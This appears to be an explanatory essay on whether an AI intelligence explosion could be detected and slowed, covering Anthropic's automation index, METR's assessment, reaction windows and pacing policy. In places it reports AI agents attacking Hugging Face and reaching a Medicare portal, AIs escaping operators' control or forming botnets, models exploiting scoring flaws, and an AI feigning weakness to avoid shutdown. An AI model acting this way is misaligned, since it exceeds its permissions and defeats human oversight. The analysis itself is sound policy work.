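Obstacles like these could prevent an explosion altogether, but they wouldn't make one depend on more chips. If AI lacked only the judgement to choose research directions, an explosion could begin as soon as somebody found a way to teach it that judgement, perhaps in a data centre that had been running for years.

Lambert also expects managers' decisions to slow progress. Compute is so scarce at the leading companies, he argues, that they are unlikely to give billions of dollars' worth of it to AI researchers, and will spend most of it on fairly certain gains for the next model. That reluctance may already be weakening. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Humans may still closely direct most of that work,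 but a company could give its AI researchers more freedom without ordering new chips.

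## What would show that an explosion had begun

The three feedback loops that could drive an intelligence explosion would leave different traces. New fabs and data centres are hard to hide, but most of the evidence for a software loop would be in one company's internal records.

### Buildings, electricity and chip sales

A large data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat. The equipment that removes the heat usually stands on the roof or next to the building, where commercial satellites can photograph it. Analysts can count the cooling units, look up how much heat each one removes, and estimate how much power the site can use. They can make a second estimate from permit applications for construction and backup generators, often before the building exists.

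Anthropic's Indiana campus, for example, would draw about 700 megawatts if its roughly 500,000 H100-equivalents were all H100s, each needing about 1.4 kilowatts with its share of the server and cooling. Nobody can hide the equipment needed to remove that much heat. From dated images, an analyst could see when each building got its roof and cooling units, and estimate when its chips could start work. But the images wouldn't show which programs the chips were running.

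Chip makers' quarterly accounts help analysts estimate the world's total stock of AI chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that this stock is growing about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. AI developers' accounts are less useful because they appear weeks after the period they cover, and private companies don't have to publish them.

| Sign | How outsiders can measure it | If AI had to build more chips | If AI improved software on existing chips |
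|---|---|---|---|
| New fabs | Permits, satellite images, orders for machinery | Many new sites | No change |
| Data centres | Permits, satellite images | Faster construction | No change at first |
| Electricity | Cooling equipment, grid connections | Large increase | Almost no change |
| Chip shipments | Chip makers' accounts | Large increase after a delay | No change at first |
| Spending | Developers' accounts | Large increase | Perhaps a shift from customers to research |

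For an explosion that needed new fabs, the third premise is very likely true, because construction takes years and people notice it. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data centre projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition. Observers might still disagree about what the construction meant, because a stock of chips that doubles every seven months already looks explosive by the standards of most industries.

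A software loop would be much harder to see from outside. Suppose Anthropic moved 100,000 H100-equivalents from serving customers to running AI researchers. The buildings would stay the same, and so would the power use, except that it would dip less at night because the AI researchers would keep working. The shift would also be far smaller than the uncertainty in Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's total compute, and estimates of how a company divides its chips are even less certain.

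Rising compute prices might be a sign of an explosion. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggests that they would rise if algorithms were improving quickly relative to the supply of chips, because each chip would become more valuable. He thinks prices may have begun to rise. But a popular product or a shortage of memory also raises the price of chips. Revenue is ambiguous too. Todd found that leading AI companies' revenue seemed to be growing faster, but attributed this to Anthropic, whose growth might slow now that it had caught up with OpenAI.

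### How much of the research AI does

A more direct sign of a software loop is the share of AI research that AI does. In September 2026, Anthropic published a first attempt to measure this, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. It uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where AI works without any human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of the task under close human direction. At AL4, where Anthropic says AI "leads", a person gives a general instruction and supervises while AI does most of the work.

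Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic's model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 model-development tasks in its internal records for July 2026, which included messages between staff. It sorted the tasks into 378 detailed categories. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude assessor gave the rating.

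Using Claude to rate Claude is an obvious weakness, though a constant bias would distort the index's level more than its trend. A less obvious weakness is that the index could jump without a comparable jump in Claude's abilities, because many kinds of work can cross the line between two ratings at about the same time. Over 90 percent of the work is rated AL3 or above, so a modest improvement in Claude could move much of it from AL3 to AL4.

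The share is also a poor measure of speed. If 26 percent of the working time went to tasks that Claude led, and Claude finished them instantly, research would still be at most 1.35 times as fast as before (1 ÷ 0.74, by Amdahl's law).

Anthropic has also compared the working hours of people and agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, agents' total hours passed people's in March 2026. By August, the agents that employees directed were working six times as many hours as the employees. These hours measure computing and tool use, as *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026) notes, and do not prove that the agents did useful work.

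The same study found that agents spend about 80 percent of their session time waiting for instructions, feedback or approval from a person. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time on its most-used research platform. By the earlier rough calculation, 5 percent of its chips could run 300,000. Human attention therefore seems to limit these agents more than the supply of chips does. If they learned to work without waiting, they could do up to five times as much work in the same sessions, with no change visible outside the company.

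Even employees might not see all of it. Mint reports that Anthropic's monitoring software flags about 100,000 agent transcripts a week for further automatic review, and that people look at about 50 of them. In some teams, reading everything that Claude produced in interactive sessions could take more than half the working week. Managers would know that AI was doing more research, but they would depend on samples and on other AI systems to find out what it was.

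### Measuring the pace of progress

AI could do most of the research at a company without making progress any faster, for instance if it produced many minor results, so researchers also try to measure progress directly. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests (37 by Todd's count), into a single score. Individual benchmarks stop being useful once every leading model gets nearly full marks, but the index can remain useful by adding harder ones.

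Figures from Cunningham and colleagues imply that a tenfold rise in effective compute adds about 15 points to a model's score. That is roughly a normal year of progress, so twice the normal pace would be about 30 points a year. Over three months, the two paces would differ by less than four points. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point more than Opus 4.7. Any single model may land above or below the trend because of the size of its training run or the tests its makers cared about, so it would take several models to show that the trend had changed.

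In the earlier example with an r of 1.2, software became 1,000 times as efficient in about six months. An index that needs a year of data to show a change in pace would show this one only after the 1,000-fold gain, too late to serve as an alarm.

A faster trend in the index doesn't have to come from AI doing research. According to Todd, Epoch AI believes that scores began to rise faster in early 2024, when AI could do very little research. Companies can also raise scores by training models more on the kinds of problems in benchmarks.

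METR's time horizons, the task lengths at which models succeed half the time, are easier to picture, but this measure has nearly reached its limit. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. Fox explains in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that longer tasks cost more to create and check, so the latest values are especially noisy.

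The uncertainty was already large below that limit. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* summarises a METR report from May 2026 that put the horizon of the best public models at about 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 61. At an 80 percent success rate, the horizon was only about an hour and a half. METR also found that at least 16 percent of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate, for example because the model had exploited a flaw in the scoring. A horizon of 16 hours might therefore look much the same as one of 60, which is about two doublings longer.

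OpenAI tests its models on real tasks from its own research, which makes the tests somewhat less artificial than benchmarks, but it chose the tasks and decided which results to publish. In a September 2026 essay, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the writer Ramez Naam read the results as flat. If he is right, they are evidence against a sharp rise in what AI can do alone on the work that matters most for a software loop. They are weaker evidence about the speed of research, because AI can help researchers work faster long before it can finish their tasks for them. OpenAI increased the share of its research compute going to coding by AI 100-fold, which suggests that its staff found the help valuable.

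Anthropic's safety policy has a more explicit threshold for dramatic acceleration. The company tests this by checking whether the pace of progress has doubled and stayed at that level. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that it had not. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the technical report on Claude Opus 5.5, released that month, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

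### What METR found inside Anthropic

The best evidence so far comes from METR, an outside organisation whose staff Anthropic let in for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR published its findings on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR's staff held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but no payment.

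METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. The estimate relies on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Scores on that index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

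The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as "confident" that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This counts against the second premise, since progress appears to have sped up without compute growing any faster. It doesn't refute the premise, because Anthropic's compute was still growing at its usual rate, and nobody knows what would have happened with a fixed stock of chips.

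The result implies an even larger acceleration in software progress. If effective compute normally grows tenfold a year, software and compute might each contribute about 3.2-fold. At twice that pace, effective compute grows a hundredfold in a year. If compute still contributes 3.2-fold, software has to contribute about 32-fold, which is equal to three normal years of software progress. This calculation assumes that the index reflects effective compute equally well in both periods.

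METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration in October 2026, but stressed that this was very uncertain. Taken literally, the estimate means Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help, rather than 2 times as fast. Most of the help came from AI assisting human researchers. METR saw only early signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

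The doubling is uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow. The speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the scores, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. To explain the lower figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's older models might have been better than their scores indicated, which would make its recent progress look too fast, or that other companies might tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

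In informal polls, Anthropic's employees reported a far larger effect. They estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considered these answers very weak evidence. People gave them quickly, and a programmer who writes code 12 times as fast may spend the saved time waiting for experiments. METR (2026) had already recommended larger surveys with more precise answer options in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. The review also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative answer.

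METR saw no sign of a shortage of ideas, compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. Its staff changed their minds about the possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment and had little confidence in this conclusion. Even if the doubled pace continues, two years of progress in one year is well short of an intelligence explosion.

### Whether the acceleration could sustain itself

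A doubled pace could be the start of an explosion, or AI could go on giving researchers the same useful boost for years. The difference depends on whether each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce the next improvement at least as quickly. Cunningham and colleagues, writing two months before METR published its assessment, call this *self-sustaining acceleration*: AI progress keeps speeding up even if the number of people and the amount of compute stay the same. They multiply three quantities and check whether the result is above 1:

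returns to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × ECI points gained from better software > 1

The returns to research are the r in the earlier estimates. The calculation assumes that software efficiency and research effort both triple every year, which makes r equal to 1. It uses about 6.5 for the last quantity, the number of ECI points a model gains when effective compute grows by a factor of about 2.7. The product then exceeds 1 if each extra ECI point raises research effort by at least 15 percent.

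Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. When r is 1, each doubling takes twice as much research as the one before, so those 4.5 points have to make research about twice as productive just to keep the same pace.

Cunningham and colleagues then estimate the actual gain. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. They assume that AI did little for engineers' productivity at the start of that period and made them four times as productive by the end, the figure Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey. That works out to a 9 percent productivity gain per point, or about 1.5 times as much research for each doubling of software efficiency. Maintaining the pace would require a factor of 2, so they conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

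The conclusion depends heavily on how fast software is improving. Cunningham and colleagues list three estimates of that rate but use only the lowest in their calculation. The table shows the results of their method for all three, with research effort still tripling every year.

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Returns to research | Gain in research needed per doubling of software |
|---|---|---|
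| 3-fold | 1.0 | 2.0 times |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 1.8 times |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 1.4 times |

If software improves tenfold a year, as Epoch AI guesses, the observed factor of 1.5 would be enough. But Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain in productivity is very likely an overestimate. METR's survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean that each doubling of software made research only 1.1 to 1.2 times as productive. The returns would also be lower if research effort is growing much faster than threefold a year, as it may be now that companies devote so much more compute to AI coding.

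The newer poll at Anthropic shows how sensitive the test is. If the unreleased model really doubled productivity compared with Mythos 5, the feedback would be strong enough for an intelligence explosion as long as the new model scored less than about 4.5 points higher. An informal poll is weak evidence for such a conclusion, but there is not much better evidence for this part of the calculation. Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no evidence for it, and they expect the gain from each extra point to keep rising as models improve.

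They also describe how a false alarm could occur. AI might rapidly improve one part of the training process and then reach a limit. For example, a program that already uses a chip at 50 percent of its theoretical speed can only get twice as fast. Progress would meet the test for self-sustaining acceleration during such a spurt, then slow down again. AI might also improve quickly at tasks with easily checked answers, such as programming and mathematics, but slowly at everything else. Benchmarks would detect that kind of acceleration very well, although it might change the rest of the world less than people would expect from the scores.

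### Would there be a gradual build-up?

Long before these measurements existed, people disagreed about whether an explosion would give any warning. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces the dispute to a 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson expected AI to transform the world over decades or longer, through many inventions that built on one another, as in the Industrial Revolution. Yudkowsky expected AI to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a few hours to a few years, depending on where one started counting.

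Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, later argued for a gradual takeoff with a more specific prediction. The world economy now doubles about every 25 years. Christiano expects a full four-year period in which it doubles before the first single year in which it doubles. Doubling in four years means growing about 19 percent a year, far more than any large economy has sustained, so everyone would know that something extraordinary was happening. He still gave a fast takeoff a chance of about one in three.

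Christiano argues that before anyone builds an excellent version of something useful, somebody usually builds a slightly worse one. So before AI is great at improving itself, there will be AI that is mediocre at it, and that AI will already speed up progress. Companies have a strong incentive to look for easy improvements, so they are unlikely to miss a huge one for years and then find it by chance.

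Yudkowsky answers that some inventions have no useful halfway version. The Wright brothers succeeded by building the first aeroplane that could fly, and a nuclear bomb either works or doesn't. He also argues that the roughly fourfold increase in neurons from chimpanzees to humans changed far more than an earlier fourfold increase from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees. Christiano replies that evolution did not select for science or technology, so it could easily miss a small change that made them possible. AI companies are trying to produce useful abilities, so they should find such changes sooner.

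Yudkowsky also argues that steady progress can look sudden to the people living through it. If an AI's intelligence tripled every year, going from 5 to 15 on some scale might lead to a minor academic paper, while going from 66 to 200 might transform society. Regulation could keep useful AI out of the economy in the meantime. An AI that expected people to switch it off might also pretend to be weaker than it was.

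Progress since then supports Christiano on how AI would start to improve itself. METR's findings at Anthropic fit his picture of AI that is mediocre at self-improvement. It helps human researchers and has raised the pace by a moderate factor for months. Nothing so far resembles a jump within hours, but this may only describe the early stage. Both men expect a period when AI provides partial help, and they differ most over what happens when it no longer needs the people.

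Yudkowsky has been more right than Christiano about what outsiders would see. The sign Christiano proposed, rapid growth in the world economy, has not appeared, although AI has apparently doubled the pace of research at one leading company. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. A software loop could speed up from here while economic statistics still looked normal.

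### Having the data and agreeing about it

METR's conclusion drew heavily on models the public had never seen. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October 2026. Including them helped raise the estimated speed-up from 1.7 times, the figure Anthropic published with its Haiku 5.5 model, to 1.9 times. thezvi argues that someone looking only at public models could reasonably see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. A company that delayed releases for safety or commercial reasons would therefore make an acceleration harder for everyone else to see.

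METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) leaves out a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic removed it to avoid helping other AI developers, according to the opening note. The motive is reasonable, since a detailed account of what makes research faster could make it faster elsewhere, but the removal means that readers have to trust METR's judgement. The assessment also covers only one company, during the weeks when that company allowed it.

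According to *When AI Builds AI*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), evidence about automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Companies could publish some of the missing figures fairly easily. Cunningham and colleagues ask for the growth in software efficiency inside each company, the split of research spending between people, experiments and AI workers, and the share of technical advances that AI produces. Epoch AI has proposed a common list of AI research tasks so that companies could report in the same terms where AI helps. Anthropic plans to keep publishing its automation index, though it expects the numbers to change if companies agree to slow down.

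More data might not bring agreement. METR reports that its own researchers and Anthropic's both saw the redacted evidence and were uncertain how to interpret much of it. Well-informed people had also expected different results. In a pilot study published in August 2025, the median estimate of the chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029 was 20 percent among experts and 8 percent among skilled forecasters. According to thezvi, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Thezvi was surprised that anyone found METR's result surprising.

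Even the threshold that Anthropic had set in advance did not settle the question. Anthropic judged that it had not crossed the threshold, but six weeks later, after reading the assessment, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought that it had. The measurements allow either answer, because a speed-up of 1.9 times is just short of a doubling and the confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8.

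## How much time people would have to respond

The fourth premise of the hardware argument is that people who noticed an intelligence explosion could still do something about it. That is true only if enough time remains for them to decide on a response and carry it out. The time to spare is the *reaction window*:

reaction window = point of no return − first usable warning − time to decide − time to act

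The point of no return is the moment after which a response no longer works. A warning is usable if it reaches somebody who can act on it and is clear enough to convince them. People will act too late unless a usable warning leaves them enough time to respond before the point of no return.

The point of no return is the hardest term to estimate, because it depends on what goes wrong. Chan and colleagues describe AI systems that keep running outside their operators' computers and form networks that are hard to contain. Switching off the original data centre would then achieve little. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

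### Two cases with numbers

Suppose first that AI can't get much further without new fabs. Construction starts in month 0, and by month 6 governments have concluded from permits and satellite images that something unusual is happening. The fabs start production in month 36, within VerWey's range of two to four years, and the first large batches of their chips are running in month 42. Governments take a year to agree on a response and another year to carry it out.

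42 − 6 − 12 − 12 = 12 months

In the earlier example, a software loop needs about six months for a 1,000-fold gain. Suppose the end of month 6 is the point of no return, and the company sends the government a report one month after each quarter ends. If the explosion starts on the first day of a quarter, the first report covering it arrives four months later. Deciding how to respond then takes three months, and acting takes one more.

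6 − 4 − 3 − 1 = −2 months

When that report arrives, the software is already 32 times as efficient as at the start. If the explosion starts two months into a quarter, the first report covers only one month of it, and a single doubling is easy to mistake for a good quarter. The next report arrives after five months, and the window shrinks to −3 months.

The last column of the table shows a scenario in which auditors work inside the company and the government has a plan ready. The auditors raise the alarm after two months, when software has improved almost fourfold, more than it normally does in a year.

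| Months | New fabs | Software, quarterly reports | Software, auditors and a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point of no return | 42 | 6 | 6 |
| First usable warning | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Time to decide | 12 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Time to act | 12 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Reaction window | 12 | −2 | 3 |

In the fab case, the warning could come up to a year later than assumed and still leave enough time to respond. With quarterly reports on a software loop, waiting for the warning takes four of the six months, more than any other step. All these durations are invented, and the point of no return could come much earlier than the end of the 1,000-fold gain. If it came after three months, there would be no time to spare even with the auditors and the plan.

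### Delays in 2026

Several incidents in 2026 show how long some of these steps took. Between 11 and 13 July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI discovered on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible. On 18 August, 29 days later, OpenAI announced a pause in part of its training. The pause may have begun before the announcement, so the decision took at most 29 days.

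On 18 June, an AI agent also gained access to a Medicare portal, part of a public health insurance system. The government learned of it 84 days later, on 10 September. In the software example, 84 days is enough for three doublings, or an eightfold gain.

OpenAI reacted much faster to another incident on 20 September. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, training resumed on 1 October after an 11-day pause, so the pause began on about the day of the incident. The public learned of the restart only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

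So a company can stop its own training within days, and OpenAI seems to have got better at it between July and September. It is much harder to tell from these cases how people would react to an explosion, partly because they include only incidents that somebody discovered. Hugging Face had an obvious reason to investigate an attack on its systems, but faster research has no victim to report it. An attack also has a clear beginning, which faster research may not. The two pauses in training lasted about two weeks and 11 days, whereas stopping an explosion might require a pause of months while competitors caught up.

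Laws take longer than company decisions. Illinois's governor signed an AI act in July 2026, but the audits it requires don't start until 2028, at least 17 months later. If the response to a software explosion needed a new law on that timetable, the government would act a year too late even with an immediate warning (6 − 0 − 17 − 1 = −12). In the fab case, the same 17 months would still leave seven months to spare. An early warning therefore helps most when somebody already has the power to stop the process, because otherwise the time to decide matters more than anything else.

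In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, a walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to greet another tree. Existing laws may not even ensure that these institutions get a warning. Chan and colleagues find that mandatory reporting rules, such as those in California and New York, either don't adequately cover AI research inside companies or don't specify what companies must measure.

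### A warning from 22 researchers

Chan and colleagues published their paper on 28 September 2026. The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of the methods behind today's AI, along with OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jack Clark. They wrote in a personal capacity, according to Stan's *The window for action may close* (2026). Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth are also authors, so the paper is not a fully independent check on Forethought's work.

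One of the paper's two forecasts extends the recent trend in METR's time horizons, which have doubled about every three months since 2024. If the trend continues, by mid-2028 AI will be able to do research projects that take people months. The authors call this extrapolation tentative.

The other forecast begins when AI has taken over all AI research. It uses a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, which are averages of estimates from three areas of AI research, so each doubling of software efficiency takes 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine take about 17 months. Progress is then more than ten times as fast as at the start, and a year's worth of progress at the original pace takes about five weeks.

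Most of the acceleration comes near the end. After a year, the pace has only tripled. The first five doublings take 14 months, and the last four take just over three months. A government that spent the first year collecting evidence would have little time left to act on it.

The value of λ is surprisingly high, since anything above 1 means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of research. With λ at 1 and the same ratio of λ to β, the tenfold pace would arrive in about 23 months instead of 17. The calculation starts from today's pace. If automation instead made research eight times as fast immediately, as Davidson and Houlden assumed, the tenfold pace would arrive in about two months rather than 17.

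The authors describe the evidence as preliminary and mixed. Falling returns, shortages of compute or data, tasks that AI can't do and long training runs could all hold back progress, and they think AI has not yet raised researchers' productivity enough to start an explosion. *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) reports that they consider an explosion far from certain. AI might also become superhuman in a few fields, such as mathematics, long before it became superhuman in general, which would give people more time.

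They expect some dangers to take longer to respond to than others. Defenders against cyberattacks can use AI to work faster, just as attackers can. A virus spreads by itself, but people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient. Early knowledge of a dangerous virus would speed up vaccine design much more than production.

Their proposals would affect every term in the subtraction. Companies would report the kinds of figures Cunningham and colleagues asked for. Auditors might work inside the companies, as American inspectors already do at nuclear plants. Both measures would make the first warning come earlier.

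Governments could decide faster by writing emergency plans and rehearsing them in war games. They could act faster by arranging with data centres in advance how to pause specific AI research. Limiting how much AI may improve within a given period would delay the point of no return. The authors want governments to prepare all this before an explosion starts, because AI would then progress too fast for normal policymaking. They also warn that a government could abuse these powers by slowing down every company except one it favours.

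### Calls for a slower pace

In late July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They wanted the ability to slow down, rather than an immediate slowdown. The letter had over 1,000 signatures a week later, according to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) in *How to pace the US frontier*. Fist and Khan later counted more than 1,300 in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*.

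Amodei went further in September, writing that "even an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time to make AI safer. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about the dangers of later models from the weak ones of that time. His plan was to place outside evaluators inside companies, then have democratic countries agree on limits, and finally seek an agreement with authoritarian governments.

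Pachocki made a related proposal on 22 November. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, he wants developers to agree on limits they will not cross until they can better understand and monitor AI. He thinks AI could start to speed up its own development in 2027. He did not say where the first limit should be or when it should apply.

Some people consider these proposals too weak. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues for pausing AI research as soon as possible and negotiating a slowdown with China. He works at the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, and thinks making very powerful AI safe will take many years, so a year or two would not be enough.

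Others reject a slowdown. President Trump opposes broad restrictions on AI development. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* reports that Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, doesn't think the industry needs to slow down, and that David Sacks, a former White House adviser, accused Anthropic in 2025 of spreading fear to get rules that would suit it. Nvidia would sell fewer chips in a slowdown. The AI companies, though, have a financial reason to want one, since each new model costs more than the last. We can't judge how dangerous an explosion would be from either side's motives.

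A better objection is that slowing AI would delay new medicines and other benefits, and badly designed rules could do further damage. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are unsure whether slowing AI would do more good than harm. They propose preparing now and slowing the riskiest research only if AI crosses a threshold that the government has set beforehand. Companies would then move resources towards safety and wider use of existing AI.

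That approach shortens the time needed to decide without delaying anything today, but it depends heavily on recognizing the threshold in time. If the first clear evidence arrived four months into a six-month explosion, the government would have to be ready to act almost immediately.

### What has changed since October

The most concrete steps so far are voluntary. Anthropic has begun working with evaluators inside the company, but *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, finds that AI companies have not kept their promise to give such evaluators full employee-like access. Amodei called for a federal law making risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators compulsory in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026).

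On the same day, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model from November until at least January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers moved from improving models to areas such as safety and monitoring. Smaller research projects continued, so the company will make up some of the lost time.

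Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research that makes later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first. Such waits would slow the software loop at the point where a new model starts helping to build the next one.

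The AI Futures Project has estimated how much time such measures would gain. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) separately ran the project's model to estimate when superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would arrive.

| Measure | Estimated median delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Postponing one training run by six weeks | 2 to 3 days until AI has dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
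| 14-day wait for every new model | 2 weeks until AI can do all AI research | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | 37 days until superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60 to 90-day wait for every new model | 2 months until AI can do all AI research | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | 126 days until superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |

These estimates all come from versions of one model, so their agreement is weak evidence. But the small delays make sense, because researchers keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse, while the newest one waits. The total delay can be longer than one wait because every new AI model has to wait.

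Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's waiting period would not provide his extra year or two. But delaying the point of no return by four months would make a large difference to the reaction window, changing it from −2 months to +2 in the quarterly-report case. That might be enough time to stop an explosion, but probably not to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

None of these measures binds a company that declines to take part. Anthropic calls its own measures experiments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, so the company could end them. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and The Straits Times expects renewed debate about AI rules and a possible clash with Trump.

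### Chips as a brake

Even if better software drives an explosion without any new hardware, the AIs doing the research and their experiments still run on chips. People can have some control over the explosion by counting those chips, limiting how many a company uses for research and switching them off.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a way to use that control. Each AI company would record what its chips do, and an independent auditor would check the records. The company would then shift chips away from research that makes AI more capable. In an example from the full version (Dean and Larsen, 2026), the share of compute going to such research falls from 66 to 20 percent, and customers get 51 percent. The chips moved out of research still earn money, so this would cost a company less than switching them off.

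Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an explosion by a year. The worked example gives a similar delay. Cutting research compute from 66 to 20 percent reduces the chips for both AI researchers and experiments by a factor of 3.3. Because both inputs shrink, research slows whatever the elasticity of substitution is. If it slows by the same factor, the point of no return moves from month 6 to about month 20. Even with quarterly reports, the reaction window is then 12 months (20 − 4 − 3 − 1), as in the fab case.

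The cap has to be in place before the explosion starts. In the original example, the government would receive the first report in month 4 and decide on a cap in month 7, after the point of no return.

Amodei would rather stop companies from training or using models above certain levels of ability unless safety has improved enough. Such a rule would leave harmless research alone, but it would require reliable measures of both ability and safety. Perplexity, the measure Pachocki suggests, shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text, but it is harder to measure than hours of chip use. UA.News reports that he admitted companies calculate it differently, which makes comparisons hard.

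Rules that don't mention compute may still require somebody to count it. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could evade almost any limit on research by using unmonitored chips. For example, it could secretly run a new model in another data centre during a waiting period.

### Competition, secrecy and efficiency

A company that slows down alone may lose its lead, but coordinating a slowdown with competitors may be illegal. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that American courts could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement between competitors to restrict output. Existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Amodei wants a limited exemption for cooperation on safety. Until they have one, companies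 need extra time to get legal advice and negotiate with the government before they act.

Competition with China limits how long the United States could slow down alone. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the United States has room to slow down because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China. As AI takes over more of the research, a country with more compute can run more AI researchers. That advantage would shrink if export controls on chips failed, or if China pooled its chips and American companies could not pool theirs.

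ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds that Chinese developers partly depend on American progress, so a US slowdown would slow them too. They are about six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. This makes a year's delay look feasible without an agreement, but not the many years that Lifland wants. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks an agreement to slow down could be harder to reach than the nuclear treaties of the Cold War.

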